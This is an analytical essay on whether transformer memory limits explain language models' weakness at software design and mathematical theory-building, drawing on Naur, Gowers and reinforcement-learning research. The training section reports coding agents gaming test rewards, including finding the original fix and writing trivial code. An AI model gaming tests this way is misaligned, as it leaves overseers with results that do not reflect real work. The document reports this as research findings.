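# Do the architectural limits of language models explain their weakness at software design and mathematical theory-building?

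## What a language model keeps while it works, and what "theory" means here

Language models write working programs and prove hard theorems, but many programmers and mathematicians find them weaker at designing large software systems and building new mathematical theory. Does that weakness still exist, and if so, does it come from the transformer, the neural network design behind most language models?

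People who blame the architecture usually point to memory. Someone who works on a large system for months has a mental model of it that they keep, revise and reuse. They argue that a transformer has nothing comparable and works only over text that it rereads. Others blame the way companies train the models, the tools around them, or the fact that the models stop learning once training ends. To weigh these views, we need to know what a transformer stores while it runs, and for how long. We also need to know what "theory" means, because programmers in this debate use the word in a different sense from mathematicians.

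### From text to the next token

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a large language model as a neural network that takes a text as input and outputs a probability for each possible next word. In practice, models use tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks, each with its own number in a fixed vocabulary. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) gives the dimensions of a family of models whose weights anyone can download. One of them, Llama 3 70B, is a convenient example, although far stronger models now exist. Its vocabulary has 128,000 tokens, and in a sample of English text each token averaged about four characters.

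The transformer, which Jurafsky and Martin call the standard architecture for large language models, turns each token into a vector and passes it through a series of layers, each of which adds something to it. In Llama 3 70B, the vector is a list of 8,192 numbers and there are 80 layers. Every layer has an attention part and a feedforward part. Information moves from one token to another only through attention, according to lecture slides from Stanford. The feedforward part works on one token at a time, according to slides from Rose-Hulman (2025).

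In the attention part, the layer multiplies the token's vector by three tables of weights to get a query, a key and a value. It compares the query with the key of every token so far, turns the scores into proportions that add up to one, and averages the values in those proportions. In symbols, the result is softmax(qKᵀ/√d)V, where q is the query, K and V stack up the keys and values of all the tokens so far, d is the length of a key, and softmax turns scores into proportions. In "the Eiffel Tower", the result for "Tower" can therefore include the information that "Eiffel" came before it. Each layer of Llama 3 70B runs this calculation 64 times in parallel with different weights, and each copy is called a "head". To save memory, groups of eight heads share one set of keys and values, so each layer has 8 key-value heads.

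After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for each of the 128,000 tokens. The software then picks a token at random according to those probabilities, a step called sampling. It adds the new token to the text and processes it starting at the first layer. The weights stay the same throughout.

In a standard transformer, information moves between tokens only upward through the layers. Attention in layer 40 can use what layer 39 computed for earlier tokens, but not what layer 60 computed. What the top layer computes for one token can reach the bottom of the network only through the choice of the next token.

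### What lasts, and for how long

Information from earlier work can reach later work through the weights, through a cache of intermediate results, or through text that somebody stores.

A language model's weights are set during training and hold whatever it learned about English, Python or group theory. In Llama 3 70B they take up 140 GB, according to *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (Singh, 2026). The weights are the same for every user and normally do not change in use, so a month of work on one company's software does not alter them. A developer can train the model further. Researchers who call for continual learning want something like this to happen routinely, so that the model retains what it learns from experience in use.

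The key-value cache stores the keys and values that each layer computes for each token. To process a new token, a layer needs the keys and values of all the tokens before it. These never change once computed, because a token's vectors depend only on that token and its predecessors, so the software can look them up instead of running the whole text through the network again for every new token. Singh describes the cache as "write-once per token and read-forever". This lookup is one reason why "rereading" is only a loose description of what happens.

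The cache is also big. In Llama 3 70B each of the 80 layers has 8 key-value heads, each head stores a key and a value of 128 numbers, and each number takes 2 bytes. One token therefore adds

2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes,

or about 0.33 MB. Naming one token out of 128,000 takes log₂ 128,000 bits, which is about 17 bits, or a little over two bytes. So the stored results for a token take up roughly 150,000 times as much room as the token's own name. For a text of 128,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, the cache comes to 42 GB and the text itself to some 270 KB.

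That ratio measures storage, not knowledge. Anyone with the text and the weights can recompute the cache, so it adds no information to them. It does hold the results of computation already done on the text. Experiments on models' internals would have to determine whether those results amount to a model of what the text describes.

The cache size per token also varies with the model's design. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) reports 516 KB for Llama 3.1 405B, 327 KB for Qwen-2.5 72B and 70 KB for DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek-V3 uses less because it compresses the keys and values of all its heads into one shorter vector and caches that. Even 70 KB is more than 30,000 times the size of a token's ID.

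Many newer models are not plain transformers. In *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026) surveyed publicly documented models and found that 17 of the 27 releases from 2026 that they could classify combine different attention mechanisms, compared with none from 2022 and 2023. Some of these hybrids have layers that compress the earlier text into a fixed-size state, which each new token updates. Such a layer keeps no separate entry for each past token, so it cannot look one up. Five of the eleven leading open-weight models that Tan and colleagues compared in September 2026 have layers like this. Kimi K3 has three of them for every layer that looks tokens up directly. All eleven models still keep some direct lookup. The comparison leaves out the strongest closed models, but it shows that a claim about what "the transformer" can retain may be true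 of one current model but not another.

Stored text is the most durable of the three. Source code, comments, design documents and an agent's notes remain when the cache is gone, but the model then has to process them as tokens, like any other text.

### Chains of thought, agents and compaction

Current models usually write intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Every token in the chain passes through all the layers, so a longer chain means more computation. A written conclusion also enters the network again at the first layer, where later steps can build on it. This partly makes up for the fact that information moves through the layers in only one direction. According to Singh, such chains push the length of a single request from around a thousand tokens towards a hundred thousand or even a million.

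An agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop with tools, such as a file system and a code runner. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program sends the model its instructions, a list of tools and the user's request. The model either answers the user, which ends the loop, or requests a tool, such as a command that prints the contents of a file. If the model requests a tool, the program runs it, adds the output to the end of the text and queries the model again. By the time the loop ends, the agent may have edited many files, and those edits are often its main output.

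Codex sends the entire conversation with every request, but OpenAI's servers don't always have to reprocess all of it. If a request begins with exactly the same tokens as an earlier one, the servers can reuse the stored results for those tokens and compute only the rest. Bolin describes a bug that made Codex list some of its tools in an inconsistent order, and the change in order alone was enough to prevent a match.

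Every model has a context window, the largest number of tokens, input and output together, that it can use in one call. An agent that makes hundreds of tool calls can fill it. The usual remedy is compaction, which replaces a long context with a shorter summary so that work can continue. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes a version in which Claude summarizes the older turns and developers can choose to keep the recent ones word for word. Another reason to compact is that, according to Anthropic, response quality falls as a conversation grows. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a blunter method, which deletes old tool results or old reasoning.

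Compaction makes most of the old cache useless because the input changes from the point where the summary begins. The system has to compute new keys and values from there on, using the summary in place of the turns it replaced. If the summary omits the reason for a design decision, the model can recover that reason only from a file or from the turns that remain in the input. OpenAI's method may preserve more than a written summary would. It produces an encrypted item that, according to OpenAI, carries forward "key prior state and reasoning" and is not meant for people to read. Bolin writes that it preserves the model's "latent understanding" of the conversation. Outsiders cannot decrypt the item to see whether it holds ordinary text or something closer to the model's internal results.

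A new session starts with even less. Anthropic's *Explore the context window* simulates a session in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The session opens with 4,200 tokens of core instructions in a window of 200,000. The servers may still hold cached results for instructions that many sessions share, but the model can normally use what it worked out last week only if a person or an agent wrote it down. This is due more to cost than to any limit in principle. Singh covers techniques for moving caches to ordinary memory or disk, and an operator willing to pay for the space could keep one for a long time.

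### Naur's theory of a program

In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued that the main product of programming is a certain kind of knowledge in the programmers, which the code and the notes do not fully hold. He considered documentation secondary and rejected the common view that programming means producing a program text. Critics of language models have since taken up his essay.

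Naur called this knowledge a theory, in the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's sense. A person with a theory in this sense can do certain things well and can also explain them, justify them and answer questions about them. Ryle argued that acting intelligently cannot consist in following rules, because people follow rules more or less intelligently, so they would need further rules for following those rules, and so on forever. Naur gave the example of Newton's mechanics, where having the theory means knowing that force equals mass times acceleration, seeing how that law applies to pendulums and planets, and recognising similar cases. He held that criteria cannot capture this similarity, any more than they can capture the similarity between faces or tunes, and concluded that rules cannot express a whole theory.

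Naur's main evidence is a story about a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run. A team he calls group A had written a good one, and group B wanted to adapt it to a different computer and a modest extension of the programming language. Group B had the annotated code, a lot of written design discussion, and a contract entitling it to advice from group A. Yet several of its major designs for the extensions didn't use facilities that the compiler already had and the documentation discussed at length. Group B instead proposed patches to the compiler that, in Naur's words, "effectively destroyed its power and simplicity". The members of group A saw the problem immediately and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure.

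With that help the project succeeded. Other programmers in group B's organisation later took over the compiler without guidance from group A. After about ten years, a member of group A learned that the original structure was still visible but that shapeless additions had made it ineffective.

Naur's second case is an industrial monitoring system of about 200,000 lines of code. The programmers who had worked on it for years found faults using the annotated code and their own knowledge, and could not think of any further documentation that would help them. Other groups, who had the documentation and full guidance on using the system, regularly got stuck on problems that the experienced programmers solved easily.

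From such cases he derived three things that a programmer who has the theory of a program can do, and that go beyond anything in the documents:

- explain how the program relates to the part of the world that it serves, including which aspect of that world each part of the code matches;
- explain why each part of the program is as it is, where the justification rests in the end on the programmer's own judgement about which principles apply;
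- respond constructively to a demand for change, by seeing how the new demand resembles what the program already does.

The ability to respond to change is the most relevant to software design. Naur observes that programmers can usually make a given change in many ways that all produce correct behaviour. Some extend the design naturally and others are patches stuck onto it. Both kinds can pass a test of behaviour, and only a programmer with the theory can tell which is which.

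He called a program dead once the team that holds its theory breaks up, even if the program still runs and gives useful results, and he called reviving it from documentation alone "strictly impossible". New programmers have to learn the theory by working alongside people who have it, much as one learns to play an instrument.

Other programmers have disputed this. In *Summary of "Programming as Theory Building"*, Sweigart (2025) objects that people do rebuild an understanding of a program by reading its source code, though inefficiently, and suspects that documentation falls short mostly because organisations neglect it. In *Holding A Theory*, a programmer who writes as codepoetics argues that code and documents carry part of the theory. On this reading, group B had the same information as group A but did not know which parts mattered. Jimmy Miller defends the original claim and thinks readers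 find it unproved because they lack the background in Ryle, in particular his division of knowledge into two kinds.

The compiler story seems to favour the objectors. Group B overlooked facilities that were in the documentation, so the case shows that a motivated team can have the right text and fail to use it, but not that the missing insight was impossible to write down. Two cases from experience, some of it second-hand, could hardly establish such a general claim. Naur softens the claim almost at once by saying that revival takes a lot of effort and is likely to yield a theory that differs from the original. The ten years of decay are harder for the objectors to explain, since the later programmers had the whole program in front of them and still gradually damaged its design.

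Naur writes that a program's theory is "inextricably bound to human beings", but it is unclear whether this is part of his definition. If it is, no machine can have a theory, and no experiment could show otherwise. If having the theory instead means being able to do the three things he lists, experiments can test for it in a person or a machine, and either may have it only in part.

### Theory-building in mathematics

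Mathematicians use "theory" for something more public. Mathematical theory-building means creating definitions, concepts and frameworks that organise a subject, as distinct from proving a given statement. Gowers, in *The Two Cultures of Mathematics*, an essay from around 2000, drew a related distinction between people. He asked readers whether they agreed more that the point of solving problems is to understand mathematics better, or that the point of understanding mathematics is to become better at solving problems. Theory-builders lean towards the first view, and his example is Michael Atiyah, who said that he had practically never started with a particular goal except understanding. Problem-solvers lean towards the second, and his example is Paul Erdős, who left an enormous number of problems and solutions. Gowers stresses that he is talking about priorities, since everyone does some of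 both.

Part of the case for theory, which Gowers takes from Atiyah, is that mathematicians prove far more theorems than anyone can remember. The results that last are mostly those that fit into some framework and that one generation can explain concisely to the next. Gowers accepts this but denies that only grand theories organise results. His own field, combinatorics, relies on general principles that often have no exact statement, and people frequently learn them from the solution of a single problem.

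Gowers's main example is Ramsey's theorem. Take N points, draw a line between every two of them, and colour each line red or blue. If N is large enough, there must be k points with all the lines between them in one colour. Erdős proved that N has to be at least 2^(k/2) by colouring the lines at random instead of constructing a specific colouring. With 2^(k/2) points, the expected number of one-coloured groups of k points is less than one, so some colouring must have none. Gowers explains that the result is famous because it opened the way for probabilistic arguments throughout combinatorics. This short proof of a given statement did what a theory is meant to do, so it can be misleading to sort mathematical achievements into the two categories too quickly.

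His essay gives a good example, from graph theory, of a definition that organised a subject. A graph is a set of points, some pairs of which are joined by edges. Large graphs can be very irregular, and they do not obviously have anything useful in common. Let A and B be two separate sets of points in a graph, and let ε be a small number. The pair is "ε-uniform" if there is some density α such that, for any subsets A′ of A and B′ of B that contain at least a fraction ε of their parent sets, the number of edges between A′ and B′ differs from α|A′||B′| by at most ε|A′||B′|, where |A′| is the number of points in A′. Informally, the edges between A and B are spread about as evenly as if someone had placed them at random.

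With this definition, Endre Szemerédi could state and prove his regularity lemma: one can divide the points of any graph into a limited number of sets so that all but a small fraction of the pairs of sets are ε-uniform. The limit depends on the required precision and minimum number of sets, not on the size of the graph. So every very large graph is roughly made up of a bounded number of random-looking pieces, which mathematicians know how to handle. Gowers reports that they have applied the lemma many times. It does not help with some other problems, such as improving the bounds for Ramsey's theorem, and he names finer classifications of graphs as one of the field's general goals.

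The definition of an ε-uniform pair is neither true nor false, so it could not be proved. It was valuable for the lemma and the later proofs that used it. Gowers proposes measuring progress on such classifications by whether they let people solve interesting problems. That can take years to find out, just as it took about ten years for the patches to ruin Naur's compiler.

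## The case that architecture sets a ceiling

The argument from memory starts with what design work demands and ends with a limit on every transformer. None of its defenders sets out every step, but together they argue roughly as follows:

1. Designing a large program well, or building a mathematical theory, takes a persistent mental model, which a person keeps, revises and reuses over a long piece of work.
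2. A transformer has only its weights, which normally do not change in use, and its context.
3. Rereading text in the context is no substitute for a persistent mental model.
4. So long design work will fail, however large the language model.

Premise 1 can be read as a definition or as an empirical claim. If "good design" just means design by someone who has a theory in Naur's sense, a mental model of the program, then the premise is true by definition and we can't use it to predict anything about the code. The empirical claim is that designers without such a model produce worse systems, and this reading matters to the people who maintain them.

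Anyone can check Premise 2 against the published designs. It is roughly right for a standard transformer, provided "context" includes the key-value cache and any files an agent reads back in.

Premise 3 matters most, and people defend it in two ways. Some argue on conceptual grounds that a theory is not the kind of thing text can supply. Others argue empirically, citing cases where models lose track. Much of the field is working on the assumption that the premise is false. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (Harrington, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) says that researchers largely frame continual learning as a matter of managing the context.

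Step 4, the conclusion, is also an empirical prediction, and it doesn't quite follow from the first three steps. Rereading could be a poor substitute for a mental model and still be good enough for a given project, and it could improve as language models grow. The ceiling is fixed only if step 3 holds for any amount of training and computation and for any tools. Failures of one year's models can't show that on their own.

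### Three meanings of "cannot"

People who say that language models cannot design software may mean any of these:

- It is impossible in principle. No training, computation or tools would let a transformer with fixed weights do it.
- It is impossible under present training. A transformer might manage it, but not if companies go on building and training models as they do now.
- It is a present deficit. Today's models do it badly, and ordinary progress might fix that.

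Only the first is a claim about a fixed ceiling, and a single clear success by a transformer would refute it. A success that came from a new training method would not refute the second. The third applies only to the models people have tried, so it needs rechecking with each generation. This matters because most of the well-known essays on this side date from 2025.

### Failures that suggest a missing model

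Conrad Irwin works at Zed, which makes a code editor with AI features. In *Why LLMs Can't Really Build Software* (2025), he draws on long experience of interviewing software engineers and says that good ones work in a loop. They build a mental model of the requirements, write code, build a second mental model of what the code does, and compare the two models. Where the models differ, they change either the code or the requirements. When a test fails, the comparison helps them decide whether the code or the test is wrong.

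Irwin grants that language models can perform the visible parts of this work, such as reading code, running tests and adding logging, but argues that they can't maintain the two mental models. They assume that the code they wrote works, guess whether to fix the code or the test, and sometimes delete everything and start over. Irwin admits that people start over too, but with a clearer understanding of the problem. People can also set a problem aside to deal with an interruption and then come back to it, or ignore the details for a while to look at the whole.

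Irwin attributes the weakness to three faults. Models are bad at noticing that something is missing from the context (context omission), give too much weight to the latest text (recency bias), and make up details (hallucination). Context omission is the most clearly linked to the architecture, because attention looks up tokens and a missing requirement has no token to look up. But a model can list what a specification should contain and then check for each item. Recency bias and hallucination are matters of degree, so they could be reduced. Irwin calls all three faults "hopefully not insurmountable" and mentions work on adding memory, but expects that a solution will require changing how models are "built and optimized". Irwin's claim is therefore about present training, and it is limited, since Irwin accepts that models can handle simple tasks with clear requirements.

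In *Just a Little More Context Bro, I Promise, and It'll Fix Everything*, Jim Nielsen builds on Irwin's essay. He writes that people often solve a problem by simplifying their mental model until the solution appears or the problem goes away, but that with a language model they keep adding context. Nielsen suspects a "false equivalence" here, and there is one, because he is comparing what a user types into a tool with what happens inside a person's head. We can't tell from the length of an input whether the network forms a simple representation of it.

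In *Insofar As I Think LLMs "Don't Really Understand Things"*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth (2025) describes a similar suspicion, which came from often seeing models define a symbol in a proof and later make an assumption that contradicted the definition. The post compares this to a world map photographed in small pieces, with all the pictures thrown into a bag. On this view, a language model can join three or four pictures to answer a question, but it doesn't assemble them all into one map as a person would, so it would not notice that the pieces fail to fit together and would never come up with continental drift.

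Wentworth infers from the output of language models that they seem to "lack a unified mental model". Someone who draws a picture they already have in mind will draw parts that fit together, so parts that clash are strong evidence that they had no such picture.

This works fairly well for a particular proof but is weaker as a claim about what models can have, because people lose track of symbols too. Commenters on Wentworth's post made this point about both students and professional mathematicians. One described playing a strategy game for dozens of hours before noticing that two of their own rules of thumb contradicted each other. Another pointed out that users constantly restart and rewind their conversations with a model, which exposes the same flaws repeatedly. People would also look shallow if their memories were wiped between debates.

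Wentworth concedes that larger models assemble larger consistent chunks, but counters that people notice and fix inconsistencies without growing a bigger brain. Wentworth is "not that confident" in this counterargument. So the claim is that models have a deficit now, and Wentworth suspects it has a deeper cause.

The observation about proofs is out of date. In November, Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis. As recently as August, *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) had listed it as a problem Claude had attempted. Anthropic then used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean would reject an argument that relied on two incompatible meanings of a symbol. Language models can therefore help produce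 very long arguments that are consistent throughout.

We can't tell from the finished proof whether a unified picture guided the work or whether the checker caught many clashes along the way. The difference matters for software, where compilers and tests catch some errors but no tool checks whether a change suits the design. One of Wentworth's commenters proposed a more direct test, in which all the sentences of two proofs that use the same variable names are shuffled together and a model is asked to reconstruct both.

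*Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs* (Kaj Sotala, 2025) begins with tasks that look too easy to get wrong. One was a sliding puzzle on a 3 × 3 grid, with six named pieces and three empty squares. Sotala asked several models for the shortest way from one arrangement to another. In Claude 3.7's solution, a piece vanished from the board and later reappeared. Four other models each made at least one illegal diagonal move. GPT-4.5 gave 30 moves as the minimum, although an online solver needed only 15. Claude made similar mistakes in fiction. In one story, a character left an item in her jacket and the jacket in a closet, then touched the item in her pocket.

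These look like failures to maintain a model of a situation, but a shortage of memory can't explain them because the texts were short. In another story, Claude gave a young character "decades" or "centuries" of experience only about 1,000 tokens after a mention of the character's age. That mention was still in the context, so premise 2 does little to explain the mistake.

Sotala thinks models apply stock patterns without checking whether they make sense in the case at hand, and compares these patterns to what another writer, Thane Ruthenis, calls "templates". According to Ruthenis, a language model retrieves the closest familiar problem and fills in the details, while a person builds a new model of the actual problem. Ruthenis grants that a large enough stock of templates would eventually match human reliability, but thinks this would take a prohibitive amount of computing power, which would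 be a serious practical limit but would not make it impossible.

The sliding puzzle also gives a reason to doubt that architecture caused the failure. In another conversation, Sotala first asked Claude how to solve this type of puzzle in general, and Claude described a suitable algorithm. Given the original puzzle in the next message, it wrote and ran a program that found the 15-move solution. The network's design was the same in both conversations. A commenter later reported that OpenAI's o3 model solved the puzzle from the original prompt by writing a search program.

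Sotala says that none of these tasks is impossible in principle and that models could easily learn all of them. But so much existing training had failed to generalize to such simple cases that Sotala doubted "this kind of an architecture" could handle real novelty. This is best read as a claim about models under present training. The original post gave 70% confidence that reasoning models, which work through long chains of thought, would not change the picture, but Sotala cut that to 30% at most after discussion in the comments. Sotala also said it would count against the claim if larger models began to generalize better again at the earlier rate.

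Sotala also predicted that models would keep improving on tasks with checkable answers while producing little that was new. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is new, so the second part of that prediction failed. The proof doesn't contradict Sotala's other expectation, that progress would stay mostly within checkable domains, because Lean can check proofs.

### Can a theory come from text?

The boldest version of this case comes from a programmer, Dave (2025), in *Go read Peter Naur's "Programming as Theory Building" and then come back*. Dave says it is "impossible" for a language model to obtain a theory in Ryle's sense. Programmers build a theory by doing the work, Dave argues, and the code and documents they produce can never be the theory itself. Because language models take in these outputs without doing the work, Dave concludes that any theory they appear to have is an illusion.

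Dave supports this with a passage from Ryle about a farmer who digs, lays gravel and drains the ground to make a path he can later stroll along. Building a theory is like making the path, and explaining a finished theory is like strolling along it. Ryle complains that philosophers keep describing one of these activities as if it were the other. Dave concludes that we shouldn't confuse an artifact with the mind that produced it.

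This argument would apply to a machine of any design that learned only from finished text, but not to a transformer that did the work itself. If Dave is right, a new architecture wouldn't help, so the argument can't show that architecture sets the ceiling.

The natural reply is that people learn theories from text too. Physics students read a textbook, try problems, find out they were wrong and read again. A textbook isn't a theory, but that doesn't mean nobody can build a theory with its help. Ryle himself mentions "teaching a theory that one already has", which would have little point if the listener could never acquire it.

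*The Fundamental Misunderstanding Fueling the AI Coding Hype*, a second essay from the same camp, concedes much of this. In it, an unnamed developer with eight years of experience uses Naur to argue that AI agents are "ontologically incapable" of replacing human developers, which is also a claim of impossibility in principle. Yet the developer accepts that new programmers can rebuild the theory after the original ones have left, although reading the code and documentation "only goes so far" and the rest takes a lot of time. The developer even rejects Naur's advice to rewrite such a program from scratch.

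If people can do this without the original team, the developer needs another reason to say that a machine can't. The developer says that language models are "fundamentally prediction machines" with no real reasoning, but nothing in Naur's essay supports that claim. The developer also says that models can't justify their decisions consistently and don't make use of what a program already contains. Evidence from software projects can test those two claims.

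Dave's statement that language models "do not do the work" is a fair description of training on text but a poor one of a coding agent that edits a program, runs it, reads the error messages and tries again. Naur's programmers acquired their theory partly through this kind of work. An agent may well learn less from it than they did, but then the problem is how much the agent learns and keeps.

Dave's claim that a model's theory is an illusion is harder to assess. If having a theory means having the abilities Naur lists, the claim would mean that those abilities break down in some cases, and experiments can look for such cases. Dave may mean something more, as Naur may have when he tied theory to human beings. Dave jokes that the essay commits the fallacy of arguing from authority, and ends it by betting that Naur is right and that models cannot build theories.

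The comparison with students also has a weak point, because students change as they study. After months of exercises, they can easily read a page that once baffled them, and they can put the book away. A language model's weights stay the same while it processes the same book in its context. So the comparison shows that text can be enough for a learner who retains what they learn, but not that it is enough for a system with fixed weights.

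### Knowledge that exists only in the context

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, makes a similar argument in a comment on Thane Ruthenis's *A Bear Case* (2025), a post predicting that no known route of progress would lead to artificial general intelligence. Byrnes observes that during training, a language model learns what is on the internet. The peculiar constraints and dependencies of one company's software are not there, so they have to go into the context. The more of this interconnected private knowledge a task requires, the more he expects language models to struggle with it, "now and forever".

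On this view, how hard a project is for a model depends on how easily a capable newcomer could take it over, not on its length. Suppose Alice has spent months on a project and her employer replaces her with Bob, who is capable but new to it. On some projects, Bob could carry on smoothly after a brief look at Alice's notes, and Byrnes expects future models to manage projects like these, even long ones. On others, Bob would be lost, as group B was with Naur's compiler. A model starting a new session is always in Bob's position. Byrnes thinks models are better than people at absorbing unfamiliar complexity over seconds and minutes, but that people keep improving for months.

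This would explain why models do very well in programming contests, where problems are self-contained, and less well on old, idiosyncratic codebases. Its distinctive prediction is that models should take on longer and longer tasks, while tasks that depend on a lot of private, interconnected knowledge stay hard. Ruthenis replied that few real projects are of the easy kind, and that even on those, someone has to judge at each stage which information to keep. An agent has to make the same judgement whenever it compacts its context.

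Byrnes also imagines training a language model on data without linear algebra or anything that depends on it, then putting linear algebra textbooks in its context and asking it to go beyond them. Byrnes predicts that the model will fail because of its architecture. Understanding eigenvectors, the directions that a matrix stretches without turning, requires understanding matrix multiplication, which in turn requires understanding matrices. The number of layers limits how many such steps can build on one another in a single pass through the network. A chain of thought adds more text, but Byrnes argues that the model processes that text "with fresh eyes" on the next pass, because its weights have not changed.

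"Fresh eyes" is an overstatement, because each pass can also use the cached results of earlier ones. Byrnes is right that the upper layers' results reach the lower ones only through written tokens, but there is disagreement over whether that is enough. A critic replied that a model could work out what a matrix is, write an explanation that suits its early layers, and then use the cached results for that explanation as a building block. The cache would then serve much the same purpose as updated weights. The critic agreed that current models are bad at this and was unsure whether ordinary training would teach it. However, the critic thought that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, might.

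Byrnes accepts that a model can, in a trivial sense, compute anything by writing out the steps of a program it doesn't understand, so Byrnes isn't claiming strict mathematical impossibility. But Byrnes doesn't expect any realistic training to remove the limit while the weights stay fixed, which puts the argument much closer to "impossible in principle" than to the other two. In *What Is Code Review For?*, the programmer Glyph takes a similar position on using notes as a kind of memory. Developers often keep adding instructions to a file that the model reads at the start of each session. Glyph says that this doesn't work and "probably never will", because the decline in quality as a context grows is "somewhat fundamental" to the technology.

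Byrnes knew of nobody who had run the linear algebra experiment. It would be hard to run cleanly, because physics, statistics and most machine learning research use linear algebra, so the training data would have to exclude them too. Testing a model on a large private codebase is a milder version of the experiment, since the codebase's particular concepts were not in the training data either.

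## The case that training and tools explain the weakness

Language models are best at tasks that companies can score automatically during training. A test suite can check a bug fix in minutes, and Lean can check a proof. Nobody can tell that quickly whether a program's structure will suit next year's requirements, or whether a new definition will organise a subject. According to the rival explanation, this difference in how easily work can be scored is the main cause of the weakness. Training that rewards fixes and proofs will make a system good at them, but the system may stay weak at design and theory-building whatever its architecture.

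The weakness may also come from a lack of tools. Programmers don't hold all of a large system in their heads either, so they rely on notes, design documents, version history and tests. A language model with the same aids might manage the same work. Both explanations predict that the weakness can shrink without a change in architecture.

### How training by reward works

After learning to predict text, a model goes through reinforcement learning. For software agents, according to Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CodeLift*, the standard recipe is a reward for passing all the tests. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *AutoCompact*, describe a typical version, which works roughly like this:

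1. The trainer gives the model a real codebase and a description of a bug or a missing feature.
2. The model makes eight separate attempts.
3. After each attempt, a program runs the tests. The reward is 1 if they pass and 0 if they don't.
4. The trainer compares each reward with the average for the group. If three of the eight attempts pass, the average is 0.375, so a passing attempt is 0.625 above it and a failing one is 0.375 below.
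5. The trainer adjusts the weights so that the tokens in above-average attempts become more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely.

An attempt could run to 32,000 tokens, and every token the model wrote in it gets the same reward, based on whether the attempt passed. Training can still reinforce sensible decisions because accidents average out over many attempts. A sensible decision becomes less likely if the attempt later fails because of a typo, but if reading the error message first helps, the attempts that do so pass more often and the model learns to do this more often.

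Training does not help with good design in the same way, because a patch that spoils the design can pass the same tests as a change that extends it naturally, and both then earn a reward of 1. The difference matters only when somebody changes the program again, after the training attempt has ended. Training may even favour the worse patch if the model can finish it in fewer steps. The same problem arises in mathematics, because a proof checker cannot score a definition, such as that of an ε-uniform pair.

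Delay within a single attempt is a problem that researchers can manage. Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *CompactionRL*, train a second network, called a critic, to estimate at each token how well the attempt will turn out. The credit for a token is then

δ₀ + λδ₁ + λ²δ₂ + …,

where δₖ measures how much the outlook improved k tokens later and λ is a number slightly below 1. With λ = 0.95, an improvement 1,000 tokens later would count for almost nothing, because 0.95¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 5 × 10⁻²³. Li and colleagues therefore bring λ closer to 1 for longer responses, so that the weight falls only to about half from one end of a response to the other.

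Another remedy is to reward progress along the way. *SWE-MILE* (2026) gives credit for milestones such as finding the right file or changing which tests pass, and removing all of this credit hurt results more than any other change tested. These milestones are still limited to what a program can check. To reward design, a trainer might have the model extend its own program ten times and score only the tenth version. Each attempt would take far more computation, and the final score would reflect both the first design decision and everything that came after it.

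Training also requires a way to score the model's work. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) argues that a reward should be easy to produce at scale, reflect what people want and be hard to game, and that the usual methods each meet only two of these requirements. Tests are easy to run at scale and fairly hard to game, but they cover "only a thin layer of intent". Language models that act as judges capture more of the intent, but a model in training learns to exploit them. Expert reviewers judge the intent well and are hard to fool, but there aren't enough of them.

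Agents can game even tests. In the Qwen Team's experiments, agents at first solved 28.57% of tasks by cheating, for example by finding the original fix. Better filtering and monitoring cut that share to 0.56% and raised the share solved without cheating from 40.22% to 60.53%. A score for elegance would probably be much easier to game than tests.

### What changes when only the training changes

If this explanation is right, changing the reward should change what the same network is good at. *RLPF* (2026) tests this with running speed. Two versions of a model were trained with the same data, random seed and optimiser, but one was rewarded only for correct programs, while the other's reward also depended on speed. Of the first version's correct programs, 36.6% were no faster than the baseline, compared with 15.0% of the second's. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) reports a similar effect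 on checking. When a trained model was rewarded further for correctness alone, its pass rate was 39.6% and the precision of its own checks was 28.5%. When the same starting model was also rewarded for good checks, these figures were 43.0% and 41.7%.

Speed and error-catching are easy to measure, so these results support the general mechanism more than the claim about design. The work on compaction is more relevant to the dispute about memory, because it concerns how a model retains its understanding of a task.

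Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-Coder-30B, a small open-weight model, to decide when to compact its context, what to put in the summary and how to continue. Instructions alone had not worked, because the model rarely compacted before it had to. They first fine-tuned it on 1,052 examples in which a stronger model had corrected its decisions, then applied reinforcement learning, rewarding it only for passing the tests. Averaged over three runs, the pass rate rose from 30.4% to 39.6% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, and from 19.5% to 24.5% on a second benchmark.

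They then ran the trained model while ignoring its requests to compact, so that it kept its full history. With a budget of $0.10 per task, performance fell by 19.9 percentage points, but with $4.00 it fell by only 1.9. So with the larger budget, most of the gain seems to come from changes to the weights rather than from the summaries. Some of that gain may be the ordinary improvement at coding expected from any further training on coding tasks.

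Li and colleagues separate the two better. They tested a larger model, GLM-4.5-Air, on 200 of the same issues, with a context window of 80,000 tokens and up to three compactions. It solved 59.8% before training, 62.5% after ordinary reinforcement learning, and 66.4% after training that applied the reward to the summaries as well. A version trained and tested with twice the window and no compaction solved 64.0%. With a smaller model, ordinary reinforcement learning lowered the score under compaction from 50.5% to 48.2%, while training the summaries as well raised it to 56.0%.

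A lack of learned skill therefore explains at least part of models' trouble with long tasks. These models are far behind the best system, which had passed 97% of SWE-bench Verified by September. All these gains are in passing tests on single issues, so design could still be as poor as before.

The evidence on training for code quality is thinner and less encouraging. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reviewed 628 studies of techniques for improving the quality of generated code. Only 70 measured any aspect of quality besides the one they targeted. Rewards based on a single automatic measure of quality often went wrong, and some models learned to write trivial code. Kadam also retested techniques against the simple alternative of generating several programs and picking the best, with the same budget. Training beat this alternative only on the number of issues that an automatic code analyser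 counted.

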